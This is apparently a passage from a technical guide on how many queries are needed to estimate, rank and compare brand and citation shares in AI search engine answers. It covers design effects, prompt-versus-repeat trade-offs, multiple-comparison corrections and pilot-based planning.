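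| Gap between the two items | Right item ahead in 95% of samples | Significant, 50% power | Significant, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| 20 points | 38 | 54 | 110 |
| 10 points | 160 | 227 | 464 |
| 5 points | 647 | 919 | 1,876 |

Halving the gap takes a little over four times as many responses. The smallest response counts are approximate because the normal distribution fits poorly with eight or eleven responses.

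*Ask Again* tests this on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The study sent each engine 200 prompts with the location set to Germany or the United States, and repeated each combination 50 times within minutes. The 60,000 responses date from 11 to 14 July 2026. Two responses to the same prompt, from the same engine and with the same location, named different first items 32% of the time.

For each combination, the *leader* was the item that came first most often in the 50 runs. They then drew 10,000 smaller samples, with replacement, and counted how often the most frequent first item in the sample was the leader. A leader was *clear* if it was at least 40 points ahead of the next item, and *close* if it was at most 10 points ahead. Of the 1,033 combinations in the analysis, 731 had a clear leader, and eight runs, a number that earlier work recommends, almost always found it. Another 88 had a close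 leader, which eight runs found 51% of the time and 25 runs found 60% of the time.

The formula predicts that, with a gap of 5 points, 25 runs will put the right item ahead about 63% of the time. So the slow improvement from 8 to 25 runs is what one would expect from ordinary sampling error, and reaching 95% would take hundreds of runs.

The true leader is also uncertain in these cases, because a lead of 10 points in 50 runs is only five runs. The researchers checked how much this matters by drawing plausible true frequencies for each combination and scoring samples against the leader in each draw. The figures for close leaders rose to 53% with eight runs and 65% with 25, which doesn't change the conclusion. For close pairs, they recommend reporting how often each item comes first instead of naming one leader, which is good advice for anyone with fewer than several hundred runs. A 5-point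 gap in how often an answer names a brand first is rarely worth 900 queries of a single prompt.

Hung and Fithian prove that a two-sided test of the leader against the runner-up needs no correction, even though the data determined which two items were compared. Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were tied, Trump's part of their combined 490 votes would behave like the number of heads in 490 coin tosses, and a split this uneven has a P value of 0.006. One may continue down the list, comparing second with third and so on, until a test fails. In this poll, the first four places passed. By the formula above, detecting a 7-point gap at these levels with 80% power takes about 874 respondents, so the poll was just large enough.

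The proof covers counts in which each independent response contributes one vote, as with first items. It doesn't cover citation shares, because one response can contain several citations. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) treats the same problem for approximately normal estimates with correlated errors. Bootstrapping the largest share, whichever source has it, is risky. In the simulations of *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024), the ordinary bootstrap interval for the largest share missed the true value too often in small and moderate samples, and theory predicts problems even in large samples when two shares tie.

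### Before and after a change

A company that rewrites its web pages wants to know whether its share rose afterwards. Pollsters have the same problem when they compare polls, and the margin of error they routinely report doesn't apply to a lead or to a change (Franklin 2002, *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*). Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example with two polls, each with a margin of plus or minus 3 points for a single candidate. The margin is about 6 points for a candidate's lead and about 8 for the change in that lead between polls. If the measured lead grows from 5 to 8 points, the true change may therefore be anywhere from a 5-point drop to an 11-point rise.

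If V₁ and V₂ are the variances per response before and after, and the two collections are independent and equally large, each of them needs

$$n = \frac{z^2\,(V_1 + V_2)}{d^2}$$

Sielinski gives the example of a SearchGPT share that rises from 8% to 11%. He argues that nobody can confidently attribute the rise to an intervention, because 3 points is less than the typical width of an interval. The rise is detectable with enough responses, though. At 2.7 effective citations per response, the formula gives about 272 responses in each period for 50% power and 554 for 80% power, and the latter comes to more than 1,100 responses across both periods.

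Collecting more responses after a change can't make up for a small baseline. If the company collected only 200 responses before the rewrite, the baseline share has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and even an unlimited number of responses afterwards would raise the power to only 73%. The company can't add to the baseline once the change is live, so it has to collect enough responses beforehand. Sending the same prompts in both periods usually helps, because differences between prompts then largely cancel. *Ask Again* advises measuring many prompts before and after a change, since the answers to a single prompt can change by chance.

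A significant rise still doesn't show that the rewrite caused it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after some of its pages were optimized. Visits to the unoptimized pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for this growth, the estimated effect of the optimization was a 1.82-fold increase, with an interval from 1.31 to 2.54, but a test with a made-up intervention date cast doubt on even that estimate.

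Drift can change citation shares, although growth in an engine's users alone does not raise them. The usual safeguard is to track comparable pages that nobody edited and subtract the change in their share. The estimate then contains four errors instead of two, because each group of pages is measured before and after. If the errors are equally large and uncorrelated, the number of responses needed per period doubles again, to about 1,100 before and 1,100 after in the example. Fewer may be enough if both groups are measured in the same responses and their shares tend to rise and fall together.

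### Several shares at once

A report may list ten shares, each with a 95% interval. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten intervals contain their true values would be about 60% (0.95 to the power of 10). A reader who will act if any of the ten shares crosses a threshold needs all ten intervals to be correct, but a reader who chose one source in advance can use its ordinary interval.

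The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the k intervals. Each interval is allowed an error rate of 5%/k, so a larger z replaces 1.96.

| Intervals | z | Increase in responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | none |
| 3 | 2.39 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 2.58 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.1 times |
| 45 | 3.26 | 2.8 times |

Comparing each of ten sources with every other takes 45 comparisons, so the last row applies. The correction is valid however the estimates are correlated. In medical statistics, *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* uses a formula of this kind to find how many patients are needed for the estimated proportions of all outcome categories to fall within a chosen margin of error simultaneously.

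Bonferroni seems to imply that an engine with 300 sources needs a very strict correction. It doesn't, because the shares add up to 1 and can't all be near 50%, where the error is largest. Lukaszewicz (2018), in *Sample Size Estimation in the Multinomial Model*, describes a method by Thompson that finds the smallest sample for which all estimated shares are likely to lie within set distances of the true ones. Thompson's 1987 worst-case figure for 95% confidence and a half-width h, the same for every share, is

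$$n = \frac{1.27}{h^2}$$

and it is easy to check. The worst case has k sources with equal shares of 1/k and all others at zero. Applying Bonferroni to those k gives 1.256/h² for two sources, 1.274/h² for three and 1.170/h² for four, and the number keeps falling after that. Three is therefore the worst case, however many sources there are.

For intervals 5 points wide, h is 0.025, and n is about 2,040 independent citations. A single share of 50% would need 1,537, so covering every source at once takes about a third more citations. *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Fitzpatrick and Scott, 1987) shows that if every share is given the 95% interval that would be right for a share of 50%, all the intervals are correct together at least 90% of the time. Raising that joint confidence to 95% by the same rule takes 2,010 independent observations, close to Thompson's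 2,040. The paper shows the same 90% result for changes between two surveys.

Dividing by the effective citations per response, as before, converts Thompson's figure to about 243 responses on Gemini and 755 on SearchGPT, if every source has the typical design effect. That figure covers the worst case, three sources with a third of the citations each, which would be unusual on either engine. If the largest share is at most 10%, the worst case by the same argument is ten equal sources, which requires about 1,135 independent citations, or 136 responses on Gemini and 421 on SearchGPT.

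## More prompts or more repeats of each prompt

A set of 200 queries can consist of 200 different prompts sent once each or 25 prompts sent eight times each. The interval from the second plan can be more than twice as wide, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Which plan is better depends on whether the share should describe the chosen prompts or the wider range of questions that people ask.

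### The share on a panel and the share in a population

A Swiss telecoms company may want to know how often ChatGPT names it in reply to 30 specific questions, such as which provider has the best internet in Switzerland. Those 30 prompts are a fixed panel. If the company instead wants to know how often ChatGPT names it when people ask anything about internet providers, the 30 prompts are only a sample, and a different 30 would give a different result.

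People who test language models face the same choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy over all similar questions. For AI search, Martinez accepts panels built to compare engines or to reflect a company's priorities, but they become misleading when presented as estimates of what users see.

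The two targets have different errors. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of a brand in responses to prompt i. Let σ_b² be the variance of pᵢ between prompts, and let σ_w² be the average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ), which measures the variation between repeats of the same prompt. Suppose a brand appears in every response to one prompt, in half of the responses to two others, and in none of the responses to a fourth. If these four prompts are typical of the population, the overall prevalence p is 50%, and σ_b² and σ_w² are both 0.125. Their sum is 0.25, which equals p(1−p).

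With k randomly chosen prompts and r repeats of each, the variance of the estimated prevalence is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kr}$$

For a fixed panel, the term σ_b²/k drops out because the panel already contains every prompt of interest, so the choice of prompts causes no error. The remaining error depends only on the total number of queries, kr.

Someone may also query only k prompts from a list of N. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for this case, multiplying the between-prompt term by 1 − k/N. Querying 100 of 500 prompts removes a fifth of that term, and querying all 500 removes all of it. For citation share, the same split applies to the surplus X − sC, divided by the mean number of citations.

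### What 200 queries are worth

The fraction of the variance that lies between prompts is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

This is an intraclass correlation, here between responses to the same prompt instead of between citations within a response. It is 0.5 in the example with four prompts. If the brand appears in one response, it appears in 75% of the other responses to the same prompt, compared with 50% of responses overall.

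Kish's expression then gives the design effect as 1 + (r−1)ρ. For 25 prompts with eight repeats each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 200 queries give about as much precision as 44 independent ones. Sending 200 different prompts once each gives the precision of 200 independent queries. The next table shows the consequences for a brand with a prevalence of 30%.

| Prompts × repeats | Independent queries, population | Interval width, population | Interval width, fixed panel |
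|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 12.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 × 2 | 133 | 15.6 points | 9.0 points |
| 50 × 4 | 80 | 20.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 25 × 8 | 44 | 26.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 10 × 20 | 19 | 41.2 points | 9.0 points |

Repeats can't make up for a small number of prompts. However many times one sends the 25 prompts, they give no more information about the population than k/ρ = 50 independent queries would, so the interval for the population is always at least 25.4 points wide.

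The 168 responses calculated earlier for tomsguide.com are enough only if each response comes from a different prompt. With eight repeats per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the same precision requires about 760 responses to 95 prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar example for tests of language models. He assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes ρ one third. Asking every question twice then reduces the variance by a third, while asking twice as many questions once each would halve it. More repeats of the same questions can reduce the variance by at most two thirds.

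He also advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent. In a true-or-false version of his example, a model at a temperature of zero gets each question either always right or always wrong. Repeats then all agree, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Computing an interval from repeated prompts

Treating all 200 responses to 25 prompts as independent would give an interval 12.7 points wide, less than half the correct width for the population. One can get a correct interval for prevalence by averaging the repeats of each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of the k averages by √k. The resulting standard error includes both terms of the variance. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with all their repeats also works, including for citation share.

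The interval for a fixed panel comes from keeping all the prompts and resampling the repeats within each. This requires at least two repeats per prompt, because a single response per prompt doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the prompt. Using the population's interval for a panel is safer than the reverse mistake, because it makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

Related prompts can cause the same problem as repeats. Miller measured this on two language model tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and the standard error that allowed for this grouping was 3.05 times the ordinary one. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the ratio was 1.88. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3 and 3.5, so the 2,500 questions in MGSM give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

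*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives the same kind of correction from a statistical model that assumes one common variance between groups. It notes that Miller's version does not need that assumption, which makes Miller's the better default when some groups are much more alike than others.

In AI search, then, 200 prompts that reword 25 underlying questions still form 25 clusters. Answers to reworded prompts are usually less alike than answers to exact repeats, so the 200 prompts are worth more than 44 independent queries but fewer than 200. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends three to five paraphrases of each question. Results should be averaged within each question before they are averaged across questions, so that a question doesn't gain weight just because it has more paraphrases.

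### When a new prompt costs more than a repeat

If a new prompt requires nothing beyond the query itself, one response per prompt is always best for estimating the population share. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a fixed number of responses. In practice, someone may have to write, translate or check each prompt.

Let c be the cost of preparing a new prompt, measured in queries. With r repeats, each prompt costs c + r, so a budget of B pays for k = B/(c + r) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula gives

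$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{B}\left(c\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 + r\,\sigma_b^2 + \frac{c\,\sigma_w^2}{r}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on r. More repeats increase one and reduce the other, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$r = \sqrt{c\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} = \sqrt{c\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The next table gives the best number of repeats, with a minimum of one.

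| Cost of a new prompt | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 query | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 queries | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 queries | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 queries | 24 | 8 | 4 |

At a correlation of 0.5, eight repeats are best only if a new prompt costs as much as 64 queries. It can cost that much, as when a query costs one cent and an employee paid $20 an hour spends two minutes on each prompt, which makes c about 67. A language model can write prompts for almost nothing, which brings c close to zero, but its prompts may not resemble what people ask.

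The number of repeats doesn't have to be exact. When creating a new prompt uses as much of the budget as four queries and ρ is 0.5, using one or four repeats instead of two raises the variance by 11%, and using eight raises it by 50%.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to spend a budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending first on new questions and then on new wordings. In a separate safety evaluation, most of the variance came from the models that judged the responses. Using three wordings and three judges, without repeats, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original plan. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges cost 120 times as much as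 the original plan and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

Repeats are more useful for detecting a change on the same prompts. The between-prompt term then covers only how differently the prompts react to the change, which is usually less than how much they differ in the first place. Miller calculates what this means for two models that answer the same 198 questions. With the variances he assumes, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (He prints 13.2 and 7.5 because he puts the variance of the difference between the models at 1/9, whereas his assumptions give 1/12.)

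### How much the prompts matter on Perplexity

Sielinski published enough figures to roughly split the variance for runnersworld.com, which had 13.4% of Perplexity's citations on running gear. He doesn't do this himself, so what follows is an inference from his data.

His bootstrap interval from 200 queries was 4.7 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.2 points. This standard error applies to the population because the bootstrap includes variation from the choice of prompts (185 of the 200 were unique).

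In his 25 repeats of the same prompts, the share ranged from 12.0% to 14.6%. The range of 25 values from a normal distribution averages 3.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 0.7 percentage points. Over the nine daily collections, the logarithm of the share had a standard deviation of 0.062, which corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points in the share. Both estimates describe the error for a fixed panel of prompts.

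Squaring the standard errors gives a variance of 1.44 for the population and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the panel. The difference comes from the choice of prompts, so ρ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. For someone interested only in these 200 prompts, the interval would be about 3 points wide instead of 4.7.

The same calculation for tomsguide.com on SearchGPT gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the population, a standard deviation of 0.8 between repeats, and a ρ of about 0.8. These results cover only two leading sources on one topic, and estimating a standard deviation from a range is imprecise. Still, a ρ of 0.5 seems realistic for planning, and may be optimistic.

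For some sources, repeating the same prompts adds almost no information. Nine domains each had the same number of SearchGPT citations on multivitamins in all nine daily collections. Sielinski thinks each domain is probably tied to a single type of question that SearchGPT answers identically every time. Only new prompts could show how common such questions are.

### Where the advice to use seven or eight runs comes from

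Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day for tracking brands, and at least eight for tracking sources. They based the figure for brands on the standard errors discussed earlier. To estimate those errors, they drew 2,000 random subsets of each size from ten runs and averaged over 1,216 combinations of brand, prompt and engine.

The target was a standard error below 0.10. Six runs gave 0.101, just above the target, and seven gave 0.081.

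Because they drew the subsets without replacement from ten runs, the standard error for n runs has to follow

$$0.370\sqrt{\frac{10-n}{9n}}$$

where 0.370 is their figure for a single run. This formula reproduces all nine published values to within 0.001. The recommendation therefore depends on how many runs they happened to collect. With the same variation, the same method would have recommended nine runs if they had collected 20, and eleven if they had collected 50. For entirely new runs, the number is about 14, as calculated earlier.

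The figure of eight for sources comes from Schulte and colleagues, who compared the set of domains cited in n runs with the set cited in all ten. Eight was the smallest number of runs at which the standard error of this overlap fell below 0.10. This measures how reliably a few runs reproduce the longer list of sources, not how precisely they estimate any source's share.

Both recommendations also apply to a single prompt on a single engine. Estimating only the average over a fixed panel of eight prompts takes fewer repeats of each, because errors on different prompts partly cancel. One run of each prompt gives a standard error of about 0.13, and two runs give about 0.09. Eight prompts are too few to estimate the average over the population of prompts, however many times each is run. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, eight runs of each prompt give as much information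 as about 14 independent queries, and unlimited runs give as much as 16.

Schulte and colleagues advise using a large and varied set of prompts. In their data, the average overlap between repeats was below 0.2 for some prompts and above 0.8 for others. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* treats seven to eight runs as a reasonable starting point but not a universal standard, since the figure comes from a small set of Swiss queries.

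### Some prompts have more stable answers than others

*Ask Again* also measured how stability varies between prompts. It scored pairs of answers with rank-biased overlap, which compares two ordered lists and gives the most weight to the top items. The prompt accounted for 69% of the variance in average stability, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Topic accounted for 3%, the engine for 1.2%, and the country for almost nothing.

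The 0.69 shouldn't be used as ρ in the design effect, because it describes how stability varies between prompts, while ρ has to describe how the brand's prevalence varies between them. Suppose an engine names a brand in every response to half of the prompts and in no response to the other half. All the answers could be perfectly stable, so stability wouldn't vary between prompts, yet ρ for the brand's prevalence would be 1. The 69% means that a few prompts are a poor guide to how stable an engine is, but it can't be used to work out how many prompts are needed to estimate a share.

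Differences in stability do matter for dividing repeats among the prompts of a fixed panel. A prompt that always gives the same answer needs few repeats. If σᵢ is the standard deviation between repeats of prompt i, the most precise division of B queries, known as *Neyman allocation*, is

$$r_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

*Position* (2025) proposes sending every prompt a few times to estimate each σᵢ, then dividing the remaining queries among the prompts by this formula. The final estimate has to be the average of the prompts' own prevalences, because pooling all the responses would give unstable prompts extra weight.

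The gain is often small. If a brand appears in 10% of the responses to half of the prompts and in 50% of the responses to the rest, the best division reduces the variance by only 6%. A small first round can also give a poor estimate of σᵢ. A prompt with a prevalence of 10% has a 66% chance of showing no sightings in four runs, in which case its estimated σᵢ is zero and it gets no further queries. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research by Cai and Rafi showing that estimates from a small first round can make this allocation less precise than equal repeats. The best division also differs from brand to brand, so equal repeats are the sensible choice for a report that covers many brands.

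The gain can be larger when many prompts give nearly constant results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreement between repeats to calculate the interval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, this method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6% with the same 1,100 outputs, about the same as from doubling the number of queries.

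### More queries don't correct an unrepresentative set of prompts

The variance formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population, but few collections are. ChatGPT wrote Sielinski's prompts, and Schulte and colleagues took theirs from questions that Google suggests for popular keywords. In *Ask Again*, prompts that the researchers wrote had more stable answers than prompts from two existing collections, one of which contains real conversations with chatbots.

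Suppose a brand's true prevalence is 30%, but the kind of prompts collected would give 35% on average. With 200 different prompts, the 95% interval contains the true value about two times in three. With 2,000 prompts of the same kind, the interval is narrower but still centered near 35%, so it contains the true value only about once in 300 times.

Martinez shows how much the mix of prompts can matter, using published data on how often Google displays an AI Overview, its AI-written summary. The rate was 51.5% for a set of general web searches, 17.4% for product searches from Amazon, and 94.6% for questions from a Reddit forum. He holds these three rates fixed and changes only their weights.

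| Weights: general, product, forum | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 39.7% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 70.5% |
| In proportion to the queries collected | 55.5% |

The three sets contain 6,500 queries. If the queries are independent, the intervals around 39.7% and 70.5% are about 4 and 2 points wide, while the two results differ by 31 points. Martinez deliberately included the sets with the lowest and highest rates, so this gap is larger than most reweighting would produce. The figures also measure whether an AI Overview appears at all, and a brand's prevalence may be more or less sensitive to the choice of queries.

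Brand prevalence can depend heavily on whether the prompt names the brand. Martinez cites a study by Sharma of 112 products that used, for each product, three prompts naming it and seven asking for suggestions in its category. GPT-4o-mini mentioned the product in 334 of 336 responses to the naming prompts and in 26 of 784 responses to the category prompts. Pooling all the responses gives a prevalence of 32%. With seven naming prompts and three category prompts, it would have been about 71%.

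Reweighting can correct the mix only if the collection contains every relevant kind of prompt. Martinez points out that we can't learn how an engine answers in other languages by reweighting English prompts, unless we assume that it behaves the same way in those languages. Reweighting also requires knowing how often people ask each kind of question, which the companies that run these engines rarely publish.

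Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt avoids having to choose weights. If one brand leads another in every category, it leads overall under any weighting applied to both. In a fictional example by Martinez, system A succeeds on 30% of open prompts and 90% of naming prompts, and system B on 50% and 60%. B overtakes A overall once open prompts make up more than 60% of the total.

If a single figure is needed but the weights are uncertain, Martinez recommends reporting the range of results under all plausible weightings. In his example, fixing general searches at 20% and varying product searches from 20% to 60% gives a range of 39.7% to 70.5%. Only better information about what people ask can narrow that range.

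## Using a pilot to set the number

The formulas so far need quantities that are unknown before data collection, such as the share, the design effect and the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Values published for other topics can be wrong by a factor of two or more. A pilot measures these quantities with the study's own engine and prompts, and a shortcut avoids estimating each one separately.

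### Rescaling the pilot's interval

Send n₀ queries, bootstrap whole responses, and read off the width W₀ of the interval for the source of interest. The number of queries needed for a target width W is then

$$n = n_0\left(\frac{W_0}{W}\right)^2$$

Suppose a pilot of 60 queries gives an interval 9 points wide and the target is 5 points. The total needed is 60 × (9/5)², which rounds up to 195, so about 135 more queries are needed.

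The rule works because both widths equal 3.92√(V/n), where V, the variance per response, is the same for both. Dividing one width by the other cancels V, so the rule doesn't require separate estimates of the share, the number of citations per response or the design effect. If n₀ counts queries instead of usable responses, the rule doesn't require the yield either.

The main collection must have the same design as the pilot. If the pilot sends each prompt several times and the share is being estimated for a population of prompts, the bootstrap must resample whole prompts, and n₀ is then the number of prompts. The rule also works for any other statistic that can be bootstrapped, including the difference between two shares. A report on several sources needs the largest of the numbers calculated for each source.

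Measurements on other AI outputs mostly support the square-root law behind the rule. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) took 5,000 ratings of a single image by a language model and averaged random subsets of them. The spread of the averages fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of ratings in each subset. The study used 50 runs per image because the curve looks almost flat from there, but the error keeps falling as runs are added, and 200 runs would halve it.

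*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much language models' results vary between runs, gives a more mixed result. In its comparison of models, the median interval was 3.19 points wide after 10 runs and 1.85 after 30, close to the 1.84 that the square-root law predicts. In its comparison of reasoning strategies, the median width fell only from 2.28 to 1.70 points, while the law predicts 1.32. Someone who wanted a width of 1.70 and used the law to scale from the first 10 runs would have planned 18 runs but needed 30. A small pilot can easily miss the occasional unusual run that widens the interval later.

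In *From Stochastic to Stable*, Sielinski uses the same square law to project when a ranking will be precise enough. He divides the spread of shares among the established sources by the average half-width of their intervals, and considers a ratio of 1 sufficient. For coffee mugs on Perplexity, the ratio was 0.61 after 34 responses. By the square law, it should reach 1 after 34/0.61², or about 91 responses. It reached 1 after 81.

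He still warns against using this projection to set a budget at the outset, because more sources become established as data accumulate, which changes both the spread and the average half-width. That reason doesn't apply to a target width for one named source, but his other two do: the design effect comes from the data already collected, and the yield varies. Those two are the reasons for running a pilot on the same topic.

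### Published widths against published curves

Sielinski's first study, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, can serve as a pilot for three sources, each with an interval from about 200 queries. It also plots how the widest interval among the frequently cited domains narrows as queries accumulate. Rescaling the three intervals to a width of 5 points should give roughly the same number of queries as reading the curves at that width.

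| Source | Width at 200 queries | Queries for 5 points, rescaled | Where the engine's curve reaches 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| everydayhealth.com, Gemini | 3.2 points | 82 | 40–50 |
| runnersworld.com, Perplexity | 4.7 points | 177 | 90–100 |
| tomsguide.com, SearchGPT | about 7 points | 392 | 150 or more |

On Gemini and Perplexity, the curves reach the target with about half as many queries as rescaling predicts. They should need at least as many as predicted, because each curve follows the widest interval, and no single source's interval can be wider than that.

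Sielinski mentions that his larger subsets come from "an increasingly exhausted pool". If he drew them without replacement, they look too precise, like the subsets of Schulte and colleagues. For subsets of size n from a pool of N, the width becomes

$$W_0\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}$$

and it reaches the target W at

$$n = \frac{N}{1+(W/W_0)^2}$$

This predicts crossings at about 58 queries on Gemini, 94 on Perplexity and 132 on SearchGPT, which is right for Perplexity, too high for Gemini and too low for SearchGPT. It is an inference, since Sielinski doesn't describe the draws in detail. It also implies that the width drops to zero at 200 queries, whereas he describes the curves as flattening there. Halving the rescaled numbers gives 41, 88 and 196, which fits all three engines quite well, but nothing in his description of the method would cause a halving.

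Until someone explains the discrepancy, the published widths are the better basis for a plan, because each is given for a named source and a known number of queries. If they are right, a planner who follows the curves and sends 45 queries to Gemini, 95 to Perplexity or 150 to SearchGPT will get intervals 6.7, 6.8 or 8.1 points wide, respectively, instead of 5.

Sielinski concludes that no fixed number of queries within a realistic budget reaches the target on SearchGPT, because he reads bumps in SearchGPT's curves as shifts in the distribution during data collection. If he is right, 392 queries are too few for tomsguide.com, but that modest number is enough if the 200 responses behave like draws from one distribution.

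### Leading sources are more clustered than average

The earlier calculation for tomsguide.com gave 168 responses, or about 180 queries, which is less than half of 392. The difference comes almost entirely from the design effect. The earlier calculation used SearchGPT's median of 2.1 from other topics, but the interval for tomsguide.com implies a much higher value.

The interval's standard error, calculated earlier, is 1.79 points. On the first day of the collection, SearchGPT returned 188 responses on running gear with 6.3 citations each, about 1,184 citations in total. If those citations were independent, the standard error of a 9.5% share would be

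$$\sqrt{\frac{0.095\times0.905}{1184}} = 0.85 \text{ points}$$

The ratio of the two standard errors is 2.1, and its square, the design effect, is about 4.4. (Using 200 responses and the nine-day mean of 6.6 citations gives 4.9.) With a design effect of 4.4, 180 queries produce an interval about 7.4 points wide instead of 5.

The other two sources are also more clustered than the typical source on their engines.

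| Source | Design effect implied by its interval | Median for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| everydayhealth.com, Gemini | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| runnersworld.com, Perplexity | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| tomsguide.com, SearchGPT | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Part of the gap may be due to the difference in topics, but the pattern makes sense because an engine's average includes many small sources that rarely appear more than once in a response, while a leading source can be cited throughout an answer. Sielinski shows a SearchGPT response about multivitamins that recommends five products and cites health.yahoo.com for all five.

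An average design effect is therefore good enough for choosing a pilot's size, but the final number of queries should be based on the source's own interval.

### How often the plan misses its target

The width W₀ is itself an estimate. If the pilot's responses happen to be unusually similar, W₀ is too small, the planned number of queries is too low, and the final interval is wider than intended. Without an allowance for this error, that happens about half the time.

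*Sample Size under Inverse Negative Binomial Group Testing* notes that this happens even when the planner knows the true proportion, because the variance estimated from the final sample also fluctuates. Kupper and Hafner (1989), in *How Appropriate are Popular Sample Size Formulas?*, found that some formulas based on interval width severely underestimate the required sample size, while formulas based on power do well even for small samples.

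The remedy is to specify how often the plan should succeed, which statisticians call the *assurance*. *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* sets out the two possible requirements, crediting them to Beal and to Kupper and Hafner. One is that the expected width stays within the target. The other is

$$P(\text{final width} \le W) \ge 1-\gamma$$

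where 1 − γ is the assurance. In *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, planning on width alone appears as the special case with an assurance of 50%.

If the data are normally distributed, the variance estimated from n₀ observations, multiplied by n₀ − 1 and divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. If χ² is the 20th percentile of that distribution, multiplying the planned number by (n₀ − 1)/χ² makes it large enough in 80% of cases.

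| Size of the pilot | Multiply by, for 80% assurance | Multiply by, for 90% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 1.14 |

For tomsguide.com, whose pilot had 188 usable responses, 80% assurance raises the plan from 392 to about 430 queries. These factors ignore fluctuation in the final sample's own variance, which matters little when the final sample is several times larger than the pilot.

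O'Neill (2022), in *Sample size determination with a pilot study*, accounts for both fluctuations. His example is an aerial survey of caribou, with 15 observations from a population of 286. Treating the pilot's variance as exact gives 29 additional observations, but the interval then reaches its target only about 55% of the time. Reaching it with 99% assurance takes 72 additional observations.

Citations are much less well behaved than normal data. How well a pilot estimates a variance depends on the *kurtosis* κ, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few large deviations account for most of the variance. In O'Neill's method, a pilot of n₀ observations has

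$$\frac{2n_0}{\kappa-(n_0-3)/(n_0-1)}$$

degrees of freedom, which equals n₀ − 1 when κ is 3.

In an earlier example, a source receives all ten citations in one response out of twenty and none in the others. The kurtosis of its surplus is about 18, so a pilot of 50 responses has about 6 degrees of freedom instead of 49. The pilot therefore estimates the variance about as reliably as seven normally distributed observations would, and the factor for 80% assurance rises from 1.21 to about 2. Matching the reliability of 50 normally distributed observations would take a pilot of about 420 responses.

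Even these figures are optimistic, because the chi-squared approximation is poor for such data. O'Neill gives the same warning about small samples and heavy tails. A pilot of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no response that cites this source, which would make W₀ zero and the rule unusable. It has a further 20% chance of containing exactly one. In that case, the plan for an interval 2 points wide would be about 750 responses instead of 1,825, and the actual interval would be about 3.1 points wide.

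The number of *responses* in the pilot that cite the source is therefore a more useful check than the pilot's size. If only two or three responses cite it, one should extend the pilot before rescaling. For prevalence, the problem is much smaller when the share is near the middle of the range. A source that appears in 30% of responses has a kurtosis of 1.8, and a pilot of 50 needs a factor of only 1.12.

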